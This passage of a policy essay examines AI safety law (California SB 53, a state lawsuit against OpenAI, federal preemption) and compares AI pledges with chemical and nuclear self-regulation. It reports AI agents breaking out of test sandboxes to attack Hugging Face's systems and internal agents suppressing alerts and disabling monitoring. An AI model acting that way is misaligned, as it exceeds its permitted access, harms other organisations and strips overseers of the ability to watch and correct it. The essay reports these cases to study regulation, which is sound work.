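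The case shows a practical difficulty in enforcing a company's own document. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and then explained what it had meant. A court could read ambiguities against the company that wrote them, but SB 53 does not require it to. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a larger gap. OpenAI did not have to report it to California, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

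- tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. KQED also says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the last item, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

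A later incident may come closer to meeting the definition. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If they did so by deception and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to tell the state. Such reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether it filed one. The 15 days also start only when a company discovers an incident, which favours companies that monitor their models badly.

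On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53, the statute written for frontier models.

The older laws suit the case better because neither requires deaths or a billion dollars in damage. They also let the state ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI operates and take away profits from the practices at issue, while SB 53 allows only penalties. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so an SB 53 violation could still become part of the case.

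Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's promises, which the state could use against the company even without a penalty clause. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and secure sandboxes, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

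OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. But Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's office as complaining that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

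The EU's AI Office has had its full powers only since August, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

### California's second round

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), it proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit that definition, which sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

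OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. It made its new request ten days before the legislative session ended. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed the proposal but found the company's description of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny".

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, which would revive parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also just signed two AI auditing laws. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits that a company needs to comply with state law.

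The registry will help settle who counts as a competent auditor, which the White House accord leaves open. But it comes two years after the accord's signatories have to hire their auditors, and SB 53 does not require an audit. The registry may first be used for the chatbot audits under SB 1119. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California might end up with its own incompatible system.

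### The federal government against the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from writing such laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected that July. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California Governor Newsom's office replied in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened laws protecting children and older people.

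An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a court can strike it down for conflicting with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Newsom has signed more AI bills since. The order may still discourage smaller states that cannot afford a long lawsuit against the federal government from regulating AI.

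Companies can also bring constitutional challenges. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and forced it to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, considers the suit a preview of arguments against other transparency laws. The American Bazaar reported that a judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. SB 53 may be easier to defend because companies can redact trade secrets and the largest ones were already publishing similar documents.

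With Trump opposed to federal legislation and Congress still deadlocked, OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules until these become the national standard. It has backed laws in New York and Illinois on that basis. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, hopes the Congress that takes office in early 2027 will pass mandatory national standards.

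Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and if it makes that choice but doesn't comply, it violates California law. If the president's task force publishes strict enough guidance for its planned warning system, California could designate it, making a voluntary federal scheme enforceable in the state for any company that opts in.

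### Whether pledges are a good basis for law

The best argument for building on pledges is that companies have already shown they can do what the law requires. Several had published frameworks and model reports for two years before SB 53 made them compulsory, so they could hardly call the task impossible. Legislators could also work from existing documents instead of inventing a procedure. But experience has not yet shown that publishing a framework prevents a disaster.

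Speed is another advantage. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months, after Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he had worked to produce a meaningful law "that he [Newsom] would sign". Even a perfect bill protects nobody if the governor vetoes it, but that reasoning can justify almost any concession.

Critics answer that the regulated companies have in effect written their own rules. A law can bind a company to its framework without anyone in government deciding whether the framework is good enough, and the public may assume someone has. Companies may also promise less once they expect legislators to write their promises into law. The EU reduces this problem by keeping the underlying duty in the Act, and New York could do so through rulemaking.

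A law based on pledges may also miss the companies that ignored them. SB 53 imposes its full set of duties only on developers above both its computing and revenue thresholds. Some of the Seoul signatories without a framework are probably too small to qualify, so in California the duty to publish one falls mostly on companies that had already done so. The EU's lower threshold covers more of the companies that had not.

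The standard set by a pledge-based law can also become outdated quickly. The companies' frameworks concentrate on mass-casualty events, and SB 53 has a similar focus. Less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents broke into another company's systems. The break-in did not trigger the law's reporting rule, and the developer responsible soon asked for a stricter one. California will review the law every year, but the annual recommendations are required to cover only which models and companies count as "frontier", not what counts as an incident.

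## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals and nuclear power

California and New York now require AI developers to follow safety rules that the developers largely wrote for themselves. American chemical companies and nuclear utilities began writing their own safety rules decades earlier, so researchers have had time to study the results. The chemical industry is especially useful to study because many companies never joined its programme, giving researchers a comparison group that the 2025 study of the White House commitments lacked.

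### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

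The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes instructed companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

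### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

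The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members did not lead the reduction. In one company-level estimate, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, compared with about 2 points for members.

This does not prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress in cutting pollution, because companies chose whether to join. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. If they joined because they found pollution hard to cut, they might have improved slowly anyway, and simply comparing members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. The comparison would make it look better than it was if companies joined because they already planned to clean up.

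King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison relied on little data. They found no evidence that the programme helped and were cautious about concluding that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the selection problem by looking for factors that affect whether a company joins but not how much a given plant pollutes. In their example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes it cheaper for Dow to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution.

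In the final version of their study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and focused on pollution per employee, found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The method also assumes that a company's experience at one plant does not help it clean up another, which may not be true. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed that the programme reduced pollution on average.

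### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined 304 accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Each accident killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for how hazardous the plants were and for companies' choice to join, the researchers estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

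The true effect may be much smaller. The result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and it implies that, without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members did. When the researchers matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

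Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies reduced accidents but not pollution because they had more to gain from preventing accidents. Accidents raise a company's liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent many of them by paying closer attention. Responsible Care encouraged managers to do so by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and the law did not regulate some of the pollutants.

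If that explanation is right, a pledge works best when it pushes a company towards something already in its interest. Promises that drive away an AI developer's users or delay a profitable model would then need more outside enforcement than promises to keep its agents from damaging customers' systems.

### What compulsory certification changed

The trade group, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that members would need outside certification. The system started in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and members must renew their certificates every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The auditors check whether the company has a system for setting goals, measuring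 progress and correcting problems, but they do not hold it to an emissions limit.

The council wanted to revise the programme partly because American laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how emissions changed after 2005 at member plants and at other plants, and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest benefit.

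These results matter for the external audits promised in the White House accord, because an auditor can truthfully certify that a company has good procedures even if the harm those procedures are meant to reduce stays the same.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission on the accident had recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO.

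INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to mislead. These inspections took place about every 17 months and applied standards above the legal minimum, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

INPO delivers its criticism to chief executives in person and gives each plant a numerical rating. It keeps its reports confidential but shares them with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer sponsored by the utilities. The rating is one factor in what a plant pays for insurance, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, so poor performance directly costs the plant money.

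INPO has no legal power over its members, and some challenged it in its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But it can take its complaints to a company's board, and during its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular problems.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can go further and order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. By 1991 the NRC required its inspectors to read INPO's reports, though not to use them as a basis for regulatory action.

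INPO argues that utilities would be less candid if it published its findings, but keeping them confidential may also have left people living near nuclear plants unaware of problems. The GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided against issuing a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

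It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such programmes at once, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities gained decades of experience. INPO executive Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit". INPO's record looks better than Responsible Care's, but the evidence that self-regulation produced it is weaker.

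### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and they cite the nuclear industry's INPO as a contrast to the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by peers or outsiders | Not required | Regular inspection of every plant | Government tests by agreement; six companies have promised outside audits |
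| A cost for poor performance | No expulsions | Higher insurance costs and pressure from other chief executives | Lawsuits and bad publicity, but no industry rating linked to insurance |
| A regulator in reserve | Few laws covered the same activities at first | The NRC can close a plant | The EU can restrict a model; the United States has no equivalent licensing system |
| A shared interest in avoiding any member's accident | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and shared accident costs | Partly shared reputation |

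Several writers on AI governance have compared AI with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. One important difference is that AI has no arrangement like the one created by the Price-Anderson Act. As Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability, this US law makes every reactor operator contribute if a major accident at another operator's plant costs more than private insurance covers. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

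AI developers share a reputation to some extent. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face helped bring about an accord that covers five other companies. But California sued only OpenAI, and Anthropic could say that its own guardrails prevented that kind of behaviour. A developer may gain customers from a rival's accident.

Protecting a shared reputation can also be a poor motive for self-regulation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies, and that this harm decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. Since members were not cutting pollution faster than other companies, the programme may have done more for the industry's reputation than for the environment. AI pledges could likewise do more for developers' reputations than for safety.

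Insurance could make poor safety more expensive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that insurers can require clients to meet safety standards, audit them, and charge careful clients less. Sceptics reply that an insured company may take more risks because the insurer pays for the damage.

AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, which is the most obvious objection to copying INPO. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and noted that few companies were involved and that regulation reduced competition between them. A utility wouldn't lose customers by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown, but an AI developer that explains its safeguards may help a direct rival. Antitrust law can also limit the penalties competitors agree to impose on one another, which is a reason to leave penalties to a government or an independent body.

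Companies that compete can still cooperate. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from nuclear power and from aviation, where airlines compete for passengers. They argue that industry groups can play an important part in AI safety, but they also make recommendations for national regulators. A co-chair of the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly said that an oil-drilling version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations should supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

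INPO's current difficulties show why the regulator matters. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. Newcomers could likewise stay out of an AI scheme while the government relies on it more.

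AI also changes much faster than a nuclear plant, so an inspector who visited a developer every 17 months would miss several generations of models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) likewise contrasts AI's pace of change with that of medicine and aviation, and adds that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

Responsible Care's auditors checked companies' procedures, and certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Audits that concentrate on an AI developer's procedures could have the same weakness, although procedures change more slowly than models. INPO combines its visits with continuous monitoring of plant data. An AI auditor could similarly receive regular records showing whether a developer's classifiers and monitors were running and how often they failed.
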